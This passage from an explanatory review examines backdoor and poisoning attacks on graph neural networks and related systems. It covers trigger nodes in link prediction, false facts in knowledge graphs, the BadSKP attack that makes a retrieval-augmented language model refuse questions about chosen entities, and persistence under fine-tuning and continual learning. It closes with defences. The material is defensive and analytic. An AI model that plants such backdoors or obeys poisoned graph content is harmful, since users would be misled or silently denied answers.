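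Zheng and colleagues also attacked DeepWalk and node2vec, two older methods that learn vectors from random walks on the graph and don't use node features. The success rate was about 48%, and the AUC fell by 11 to 25 points. The researchers suggest that these methods can't learn the trigger's features and depend more on the graph's structure, which the trigger disturbs. If so, node features help a GNN separate triggered pairs from clean ones.

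*Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, which introduced the one-node trigger mentioned earlier, reports much better dormancy. This attack joins the same new node to both ends of a missing link and gives it feature values that are rare in the graph. With poisoned pairs equal to 1% of the number of nodes, or about 27 pairs on Cora, the success rate was between 88% and 99.9% on four graphs and four models. The AUC changed by anything from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 0.6. (At poisoning rates of 2% and 5%, the results for one graph almost repeat those for another, which suggests a copying error, so the 1% results are safer to use.)

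Part of this success may come from ordinary link prediction rather than a backdoor. Two people with a friend in common are more likely to know each other, and many link predictors use this pattern. A trigger node joined to both ends of a missing link gives them a neighbour in common, so even a model without a backdoor may raise the link's score.

Suppose node A and its three neighbours all have the vector $(1,0)$, and node B and its three neighbours all have $(0,1)$. One averaging layer leaves these vectors unchanged. A common type of link predictor passes the inner product of A's and B's vectors through $\sigma$, which here gives $\sigma(0)=0.5$. If a new node with the vector $(1,1)$ is joined to both, the average for A becomes $(1, 0.2)$ and the average for B becomes $(0.2, 1)$. Their inner product is 0.4, and the predicted probability rises to 0.60. If the new node has the vector $(3,3)$,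 the probability is 0.84. Both increases occur without any tampering with the model. The success rates in these two papers don't subtract this effect, which could be measured by testing the same triggers on models without a backdoor.

A forged link may also score too low to promote anything. Outside GIC, the links that Zheng and colleagues successfully forged had average confidence scores between 54% and 71%. That is enough if the model accepts any link above 50%, but it might not be enough to reach a top-ten list, where the false link has to outscore thousands of others, including some that the model rates at 90% or more.

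The one-node trigger also doesn't work in a recommender's graph of users and items. Users link only to items and items only to users, so no node can be a neighbour of both a user and an item. The shortest new path an attacker could build between them has three edges and passes through another item and another user. Li, Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the promoted items' vectors instead of building a path to each target user.

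A payment company might use link prediction to find accounts that probably belong to the same fraud ring, and a fraudster would want the model to miss those links. Both attacks instead make a model predict a link where there isn't one, and Zheng and colleagues list hiding a real link as something their method can't yet do. An attacker could in principle train for that outcome by swapping the labels, but the trigger's shared neighbour would make the two accounts look more connected, which would work against the attack. These experiments give more support to a different harm, in which false links tie innocent accounts to a fraud ring or overwhelm investigators with false leads.

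### Graphs with several kinds of link

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (DDoS attack, launched by, Mirai), where Mirai is a piece of malware. Embedding models give each entity a vector $\phi$ and each relation $r$ a transformation $\psi_r$. One way to score a possible fact is

$$\mathrm{score}(h,r,t) = -\big\|\psi_r(\phi_h)-\phi_t\big\|$$

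so a fact scores highly if the relation carries the head's vector close to the tail's. Suppose "sore throat" is at $(1,0)$ and the relation "symptom of" adds $(2,1)$, which gives $(3,1)$. If "flu" is at $(3,1.5)$ and "cold" is at $(3,2)$, flu scores $-0.5$ and cold scores $-1$, so flu ranks higher.

A GNN can produce the entity vectors by message passing, with a separate weight matrix for each relation. An attacker could plant a backdoor in such a GNN during training, as in any other, and the separate matrices might even make this easier. Clean data barely constrain the matrix of a relation that almost never occurs, just as they don't constrain the weight on an unused feature. No experiment cited here tests this for predicted facts, and success rates published for graphs with one kind of link may not hold for graphs with many.

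Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, compared how five existing attacks on node classification performed on three graphs with one kind of node and link, and on three with several kinds, where nodes could be papers, authors or fields of research, for example. The attack budget is the number of nodes and links added, as a percentage of those in the training graph.

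| Budget | ASR, one kind of link | ASR, several kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.1% | 43.8% |
| 3% | 87.3% | 52.4% |
| 5% | 90.2% | 56.8% |
| 10% | 92.7% | 61.2% |

In a citation graph where papers connect only through their authors, an attacker can't join a trigger paper directly to a victim paper and needs an extra author node between them. These extra nodes use up the budget, so the same budget poisons fewer victims, which explains some of the gap in the table. The graphs and GNNs also differ between the two columns. The comparison supports the conclusion that subgraph triggers use more of the budget when links have types, but it is weaker evidence on whether models with typed links are less likely to learn a backdoor.

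Chen, Li and colleagues therefore use a relation as the trigger. The attacker chooses an existing node in advance, and other nodes activate the backdoor by connecting to that node through a particular sequence of link types. In their example of a cryptocurrency network, the attacker's account connects to the trigger account by using the same smart contract. The attacker needs to add only one edge and needs only an ordinary user's access. In the second version of the attack, the attacker copies the trigger account and connects the copy to someone else's account, which could lead the model to flag an innocent customer as a fraudster.

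A relation-based trigger might be harder to find than an odd-looking subgraph because all its nodes and edges can be of ordinary types. But this attack, like the one in *HeteroHBA* (2025), changes a node's label rather than inserting a false fact. Most of the direct evidence on knowledge graphs comes from question-answering systems, and much of it isn't about backdoors in the strict sense.

### False facts that act at once

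In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), Xi, Du and colleagues, several of whom helped design GTA, attacked models that combine facts to answer questions such as "how can a company mitigate the malware that targets this software and launches this kind of attack?" These models use embeddings of the kind described above and aren't GNNs. The attacker picks a pattern that may occur in questions and an answer for the model to give when it does. In the medical test, the pattern was a sore throat and the attacker's chosen diagnosis was a cold.

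The experiments tested three methods of attack: adding false facts to the knowledge graph, planting misleading evidence that users then include in their questions, and doing both. For questions that contain the pattern, the table gives the percentage in which the attacker's answer appeared in the top five.

| Test | No attack | False facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | 5 | 55 | 63 | 71 |
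| Security fix | 4 | 59 | 70 | 72 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2 | 37 | 42 | 52 |
| Medical treatment | 10 | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| General facts (Freebase) | 0 | 62 | 73 | 88 |
| Word relations (WordNet) | 0 | 50 | 85 | 86 |

On other questions, accuracy measures fell by at most about five percentage points. The paper calls this a backdoor attack because the wrong answer appears only when the pattern does. But if the attacker uses only false facts, they need do nothing more once the system has absorbed them, and the next doctor who asks about a sore throat may get the wrong answer. This is data poisoning with a narrow target. As with the semantic triggers discussed earlier, whether it is dormant depends on whether an ordinary question about a sore throat counts as clean.

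An attacker who uses only misleading evidence changes what goes into the question and leaves the model and its facts alone, so the attack is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor. For instance, a malware author might add an unnecessary feature so that analysts describe the malware differently in their question. The combined method acts at both stages, but each half also works alone, so its success doesn't show that the model has learned to misbehave only when a trigger is present.

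A company would have to look for poisoned facts and dormant backdoors in different ways. Poisoned facts produce wrong answers to ordinary questions, so a doctor who knows the subject can catch the errors, and an editor can trace them to the false facts and delete those facts. Neither check would find a dormant backdoor in the weights. Questions with more conditions were also harder to corrupt, because the false facts interfere with one condition while the others still point to the right answer.

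An attacker is more likely to be able to add false facts to a knowledge graph than to control a recommender's training. Xi, Du and colleagues point out that security databases have to take in new threat reports quickly, often from public sources. Medical knowledge graphs rely more on curated sources, but they also draw on third-party data as they grow.

Graph-based retrieval, which helps a language model answer questions from a large set of documents, is exposed in a similar way. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes software that splits documents into chunks, extracts triples from each, joins them into a knowledge graph, and gives the language model summaries of the relevant parts. The paper's attacks edit the source text, so the graph comes out wrong and later answers can inherit the error. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) tests attackers with increasing access, from only seeing how the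 system ranks its results to being able to delete links between pieces of evidence. These attacks can spread false facts through search and question answering, but they don't alter a trained model's weights or involve a dormant backdoor.

### A GNN inside a question-answering system

*BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for a real GNN backdoor in this setting. It attacks systems that find the part of a knowledge graph relevant to a question and pass it to a language model both as plain text and as a vector that a GNN computes from it. The vector is called a soft prompt because the language model receives it alongside the words.

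The GNN seems to give the system some protection against instructions hidden in text. When Lyu and colleagues hid an instruction in the text attached to Cornell University, three systems that used only text refused to answer questions about the university. Two systems with a soft prompt still named its newspapers correctly. The test covered only ten questions about one entity. The researchers suggest that the soft prompt keeps the language model's attention on the question. If so, an attacker who can change the soft prompt can also use that influence against the user.

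The attack adds up to 15 nodes around a chosen entity, with text designed to alter the GNN's output. It was tested in two versions. In the "frozen" version, the attacker only poisons the knowledge graph, and the GNN and the component that produces the soft prompt are clean. In the "trojaned" version, the attacker also supplies an altered soft-prompt component, which the user then fine-tunes on clean data. Only this version changes the model. The table shows how often the G-Retriever system refused to answer questions about the chosen entity.

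| Entity | Clean component | Altered component |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 93% | 100% |
| Chicago | 100% | 100% |
| Joe Biden | 97% | 97% |
| Cornell University | 97% | 87% |

The altered component made little difference to refusals. When the attacker wanted irrelevant answers instead, it raised the success rate from 88% to 100% for two entities, from 95% to 100% for a third, and left the fourth at 100%. This comparison with a clean model, which the recommender attack lacked, suggests that the poisoned nodes account for most of the attack's success. The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions also differed in accuracy before any attack.

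The evidence that the altered component stays dormant is incomplete. Changes in accuracy on questions about other entities ranged from a five-point loss to a seven-point gain. But a dormant backdoor should also leave questions about a chosen entity, such as Cornell, unharmed until the poisoned nodes enter the graph, and the accuracy figures exclude those questions. A direct test would run the altered component on them with a clean graph.

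A backdoored search assistant could refuse to discuss one company or politician while answering everything else normally, and users might mistake the refusals for a deliberate policy. Irrelevant or misleading answers would be worse, since people may act on them.

Filtering the text is a poor defence. Lyu and colleagues removed text that a language model flagged as unnatural, a common check for hidden instructions. With the clean component, G-Retriever still refused 79% to 97% of questions about the chosen entities. Its accuracy on other questions fell by 26 to 31 points because the filter also deleted legitimate entries, which are often short labels rather than full sentences.

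One proposed check is whether the soft prompt still steers the language model towards the question. A company could also keep a clean copy of the supplied component and give both versions the same part of the graph. If only the supplied version produces a refusal, the problem probably lies in its weights. If both do, the company should look for false entries in the knowledge graph.

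## The risk in reused and continually updated models

A dormant backdoor lets an attacker decide when to do harm. After a tampered fraud detector passes its tests and enters service, the attacker can save the trigger for the accounts that matter most and wait, perhaps for years, until nobody is watching the model closely. Monitoring average performance won't reveal much. If the detector checks a million accounts a month and 50 carry the trigger, missing all 50 lowers its accuracy by at most 0.005 percentage points. But if the attacker steals $20,000 through each of those accounts, the company loses $1 million.

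Heavy use could still give the attacker away, because investigators who review missed frauds might notice that the accounts have similar neighbours.

The backdoor also has to survive further training. Companies often fine-tune a GNN they download, and those that run one for years have to update it as fraud changes. This training changes the weights, so it might erase the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning a tampered model

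Xi and colleagues tested GTA on a GNN that other researchers had published after pre-training it on ChEMBL, a dataset of 456,000 molecules with results from 1,310 kinds of biochemical test. The attacker altered the model's weights using a small sample of data from the user's eventual task, which was to classify molecules from either the AIDS or the Toxicant dataset. The user then added a one-layer classifier, unknown to the attacker, and fine-tuned the whole model on 40% of the task data. The researchers tested it on the other 60%, attaching triggers to a quarter of those molecules.

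| Share of task data the attacker had | AIDS: ASR | AIDS: loss of clean accuracy | Toxicant: ASR | Toxicant: loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 94.4% | 1.5 points | 92.5% | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 99.0% | 1.2 points | 96.4% | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 100% | 0.3 points | 99.2% | 0.0 points |

One percent of the data is about 20 molecules in the AIDS dataset and 103 in the Toxicant dataset. In the top row, the attacker had only four molecules from the AIDS dataset.

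Xi and colleagues suggest that models which transfer well to new tasks are also more vulnerable, because GTA did slightly better here than on GNNs they had pre-trained themselves. The evidence is mixed. With 1% of the data, GTA's success rate was higher here on AIDS (99.0% versus 98.0%) but lower on Toxicant (96.4% versus 99.8%).

The choice of classifier made only a moderate difference. On Toxicant, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time with a naive Bayes classifier, 94.0% with gradient boosting and 90.1% with a random forest. GTA gives triggered molecules internal vectors similar to those of the target class, and most simple classifiers will give similar vectors the same label. A random forest can't pass training signals back to the GNN, so the GNN's weights presumably stayed unchanged in that test. The result shows that the attack works with an unfamiliar classifier, but not that it survives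 fine-tuning.

The main results address fine-tuning, but they don't include a test of the same triggers on an untampered GNN that had gone through the same fine-tuning. If some triggers were really adversarial examples, they could keep working even if fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor.

A backdoor might survive fine-tuning because the user's clean data contain no triggers, so the model isn't trained to respond to them correctly. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because it changes weights that the backdoor relies on. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning two tampered models, SAMGPT and MDGPT, lowered the success rates of earlier attacks. The paper's own attack, which adds a training term for persistence, kept a high success rate. A company therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to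 remove a backdoor.

### An attack on graph foundation models

A graph foundation model is a GNN, or a similar network, pre-trained for use on many graphs and tasks. Many of these models work on graphs whose nodes carry text, such as papers with abstracts. Training moves the vector for a node's neighbourhood closer to the vector a language model computes from the node's text. The model can then classify a paper by finding the class description whose vector is closest to the paper's.

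This training gives some protection against ordinary graph triggers. If an attacker attaches a trigger to a node but the node's text still describes its true subject, the text pulls the node's vector back toward that subject. *Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that on Cora, with a graph trigger alone, only 6% of the attacked nodes ended up closer to the target class's description than to their own, the same share as in a clean model.

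In the STAG attack, the attacker therefore poisons a public graph with trigger nodes and a fixed phrase, and also supplies the text encoder, which turns text into vectors. This encoder adds a hidden series of learned vectors to the start of every text. When the user trains the graph model normally, the training plants the backdoor. The share of attacked nodes closer to the target description rose to 97%.

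Lin and colleagues tested STAG on three foundation models and four graphs. The table gives averages over the four graphs, in percent.

| Model | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP | 55.6 | 54.6 | 96.1 |
| GraphGPT | 71.5 | 72.3 | 96.7 |
| G2P2 | 53.7 | 51.2 | 100.0 |

The largest drop in accuracy was 3.4 percentage points, for G2P2 on two of the graphs. On one of them, OGB-arxiv, its accuracy fell from 22.3% to 18.9%, a loss of about 15% of its correct answers.

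The attack's average success rate stayed above 95% on Cora and OGB-arxiv against each of three defences: pruning dissimilar links, removing outlying nodes and removing unusual links. But earlier attacks had already beaten pruning and outlier removal, and the experiments didn't test the attack against RIGBD or PRAETORIAN.

The attacker in these tests is also very powerful. By default, STAG poisons 40% of nodes and gives each trigger eight nodes. If the 40% refers to the training nodes, that means about 650 poisoned papers on Cora and about 5,200 trigger nodes added to a graph of 2,708. Anyone who compared the download with the original would see that it had almost tripled in size. Lin and colleagues report that the success rate was already high when they poisoned 10%, but even that would add about 1,300 nodes. Yang and colleagues needed only 10 poisoned nodes on Cora to plant backdoors in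 ordinary GNNs.

### Models that keep learning

In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of tasks without going back to all its old data. The usual problem is forgetting, because training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from earlier ones. Replay methods counter this by storing a summary of old examples and retraining on it. Regularisation methods discourage changes that would damage old knowledge, and isolation methods give each task its own parameters and freeze the rest.

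In *BadGCL*, Li and colleagues ask whether these methods also protect a backdoor. Their attacker fully controls training on the first task, including the loss and the weights, and can poison a small share of that task's data. The attacker has no access after that, and nobody tampers with later training.

The experiments used four graphs, each split into 20 to 35 tasks of two classes. The longest sequence came from CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes. The table shows results on CoraFull after the last task, for a replay system called PDGNNs. In the easier test, the model is given the task an input belongs to and chooses between two classes. In the harder one, it chooses among all 70. P-Trojan is an attack that Li and colleagues adapted from language models.

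| Attack | Two classes: clean accuracy | Two classes: ASR | 70 classes: clean accuracy | 70 classes: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – | 78.1% | – |
| Eight earlier graph attacks | 72.5–86.4% | 49.8–55.4% | 13.8–18.8% | 3.0–3.1% |
| P-Trojan | 85.3% | 89.4% | 58.7% | 67.9% |
| BadGCL | 92.5% | 99.5% | 77.9% | 98.7% |

The eight earlier attacks started with success rates close to 100% but had almost no effect by the end. With two classes, a success rate near 50% is about what a model with no backdoor would score, since the test also counts inputs that already belong to the target class.

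This fading is only weak evidence that backdoors disappear as a model is updated, because in the harder test the attacked models also lost most of their ordinary knowledge. Their clean accuracy fell from 78% to between 14% and 19%, a surprisingly large drop from poisoning one task in 35. Whatever the cause, a model that has forgotten its old tasks would be expected to forget an old backdoor too. The results don't show whether an ordinary backdoor would fade in a model that could still perform its old tasks.

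BadGCL's own results are more consistent. Its final success rate was between 94% and 100% on all four graphs with two replay systems and one regularisation system, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.9 points. With an isolation system, the success rate was always 100%, because later tasks never change the parameters that hold the backdoor.

Li and colleagues explain the persistence by comparing two losses. Let $L_{\mathrm{cl}}$ be the loss on clean examples from the first task, $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ the loss on triggered examples with the target label, and $\Phi$ the difference between them. For the weights $\theta_t$ after task $t$,

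$$L_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta_t) = L_{\mathrm{cl}}(\theta_t) + \Phi(\theta_t)$$

A method that prevents forgetting keeps the clean loss $L_{\mathrm{cl}}$ low. If the gap $\Phi$ also stays small, the backdoor loss $L_{\mathrm{bd}}$ has to stay low, and the backdoor survives. For example, with a clean loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.15, the backdoor loss is 0.25, so the model typically gives the target class a probability of about 78%. BadGCL is designed to keep the gap small by choosing a trigger that the model can learn through the same kind of weight changes as the clean task.

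The proof that this works is less convincing. Li and colleagues bound how fast $\Phi$ can grow, and one term in the bound compares two gradients, meaning the directions in which training would push the weights. Both are computed on clean inputs, one with true labels and the other with the target label. Neither involves the trigger, so a better trigger can't shrink this term, although Li and colleagues argue that it does. They also don't calculate the bound's constants, so their experiments are better evidence of persistence than the theory.

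Existing defences did little to stop BadGCL on CoraFull. RIGBD left the attack's success rate at about 94% to 95%. A²GBD, the strongest of the five, left it at 92% in the easier test and 89% in the harder one, and lowered clean accuracy by eight to nine points.

Li and colleagues also replaced a later task with the poisoned first task, and the attack success rate rose again. In their interpretation, repeating harmless old material revived the backdoor. But if the repeated task still contained the poisoned examples, the attacker had poisoned the model a second time.

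Each task in these benchmarks brings new classes, whereas updates to a fraud detector usually bring new examples of the same two classes, legitimate and fraudulent. Li and colleagues also measured success only on inputs from the first task. Attaching the trigger to inputs from later tasks would more closely resemble a fraudster opening an account years after the attack.

### Four conditions for harm

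A backdoor causes harm only if four things happen. The attacker gets access to the training data or the model ($A$), the backdoor survives training and updates ($S$), the attacker manages to place the trigger in a real input ($T$), and the wrong prediction leads to a payoff ($H$). The probability of all four is

$$P(A)\;P(S\mid A)\;P(T\mid A,S)\;P(H\mid A,S,T)$$

Published success rates mostly measure the second factor, because the researchers give themselves access and attach the triggers. Suppose the four probabilities are 2%, 80%, 50% and 50% (invented numbers), which makes the overall risk 0.4%. Raising the second to 99% increases the risk only to about 0.5%, whereas doubling the chance of access doubles the risk.

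An average like this can mislead because attackers look for companies where the weak conditions are easy to meet. It can also mislead because one tampered model can reach every company that downloads it, so the risks to those companies are not independent.

On an open payment platform, gaining access and placing the trigger are fairly easy, because fraudsters can open accounts and may be able to influence labels through user reports. They also keep the money they steal. But they can't be sure the backdoor will survive, because they don't know how the platform filters its data or how often it retrains the model from scratch.

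A bank might use a GNN to look for intruders in its computer network, where the nodes are machines and the edges are logins. Outsiders can't add anything to this graph, so poisoning its data is hard, but the bank might still download a tampered model or hire a dishonest contractor. Placing the trigger is also hard from outside, but an intruder who controls a few machines can do it by creating new connections between them. The bank most needs the detector to work during such a break-in.

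Whether an attacker can place a trigger also depends on what the graph represents. Xi and colleagues tested this with Android apps, which they represented as graphs of function calls. They limited the trigger to changes they could make in a working app, such as adding calls that do nothing. The attack succeeded 94.3% of the time when it changed only the connections, compared with 97.2% without the limits. They confirmed that the altered apps still ran once installed, but note that someone who decompiled an app might find and remove the useless calls.

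Other inputs are harder to alter. Xi and colleagues mention fingerprints, which people can't easily change, and social networks, where an attacker may control only a few accounts and ordinary activity may soon undo the fake links.

Molecules, the source of GTA's best-known results on reused models, are another difficult case. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, point out that chemistry software normally checks a molecule before it reaches a model and rejects, for instance, atoms with too many bonds. When they added such a check and a test that the molecule's written formula matches its graph, many triggers from earlier attacks failed, and those attacks succeeded much less often. GTA replaces part of a molecule with a trigger without checking the chemistry, so its reported success rates may well be higher than it would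 achieve in a real laboratory.

The same paper shows that the check isn't enough. Its own attack adds a chemically valid fragment, chosen to make the molecule as similar as possible to real members of the target class. All the poisoned molecules pass the check, and the attack still has a high success rate. Some of that success may come from the similarity itself, which could also change the prediction of a model without a backdoor. Adding a fragment can also change a molecule's real properties, in which case the target label might be correct.

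### How much alarm the evidence justifies

Researchers carried out all the GNN backdoor attacks described so far in the laboratory, mostly on public benchmarks such as Cora, where misclassifying a paper earns an attacker nothing. A large platform has more data, messier labels and safeguards around the model, such as spending limits and human reviewers. The two newest attacks also assume that the attacker has a lot of control. In STAG, the attacker supplies both the training graph and the text encoder, and in BadGCL, the attacker runs the first round of training.

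Anyone with that much control might find a simpler way to profit. A fraudster can also try to fool an untampered detector by making accounts look ordinary, which requires no access to training. A backdoor is worth the extra effort mainly when the attacker wants to reuse it many times, sell it to others or be sure it will work when needed.

Official agencies treat poisoning as a present danger. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is guidance on AI supply chains that agencies in several other countries also endorsed, including the US National Security Agency. It lists backdoor poisoning among the risks and says that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and several organisations have been victims. But it gives no details of those attacks and doesn't say that any involved a GNN or a backdoor. None of the incidents listed by NIST, mentioned earlier,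 involved a GNN.

The guidance has firmer evidence of attacks through shared models. People still upload model files containing malicious code to popular sharing sites, whose security checks miss some of them. This attack differs from a backdoor in a GNN because the code runs when someone opens the file and doesn't depend on the model's predictions. But it shows that criminals already spread harmful files through model sharing, which is also how a tampered GNN would reach its users.

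The lack of a documented GNN case is only mildly reassuring. A company that found the fraud might blame an ordinary model error, and it would have little reason to publish the details.

### Precautions for each condition

An attack is usually easiest to stop before the data or model arrives. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to use trusted sources, quarantine outside data until they have tested it, and record where each component came from. In earlier guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and US agencies also treated the data supply chain and poisoned data as major risks. For a graph, it is useful to record who added each node, edge and label, and when. If a contributor later turns out to be dishonest, the organisation can remove everything that person added and retrain the model.

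Checksums and weights-only file formats are common safeguards, but neither rules out a backdoor. A checksum shows that a file is the one the publisher released, but not that the release was clean. It would reveal that someone had altered a well-known text encoder, as in STAG, if the user compared the file with the original release. Weights-only formats block malicious code, but a GNN backdoor is stored in the weights, so the file can still contain it.

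A company can stop a backdoor from surviving by retraining the model from scratch on data it has verified. Fine-tuning takes less computation but is less reliable. If the system learns continually, the company should inspect the data for the first task most carefully, because later training may protect whatever the model learned from it. Inspecting the data wouldn't stop the attacker in BadGCL, who controls the training, so the company should also run the first round of training on its own machines.

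Limits on who can add nodes and edges make the trigger harder to place. A closed network can enforce strict limits, but an open platform can't refuse new customers. It could instead delay the influence of new links. For example, it could score an account twice, once with all its links and once with only those older than 30 days, and hold large payments if the new links change the label from fraudulent to legitimate. A patient attacker could create the links months ahead, but would have to keep the accounts open and unnoticed for longer.

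The company's last chance to intervene is when the model makes a prediction. It could test accounts by random link deletion, as described earlier. If each account needed 20 copies of the graph, testing a million accounts would take a lot of computation, but testing only those with the thousand largest payouts would take little. The company also needs to screen for unusual feature values to cover feature-based triggers.

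A second model can help with high-stakes decisions. The guidance recommends training several models on different data and investigating when they disagree, though it warns that this may be impractical for lower-risk uses. The models should come from separate sources so that they don't share poisoned data. The company should also save a copy of the account's neighbourhood whenever it makes an important decision. If the account later proves fraudulent, the fraudster may already have deleted the links that formed the trigger, and only the saved copy would still show them.
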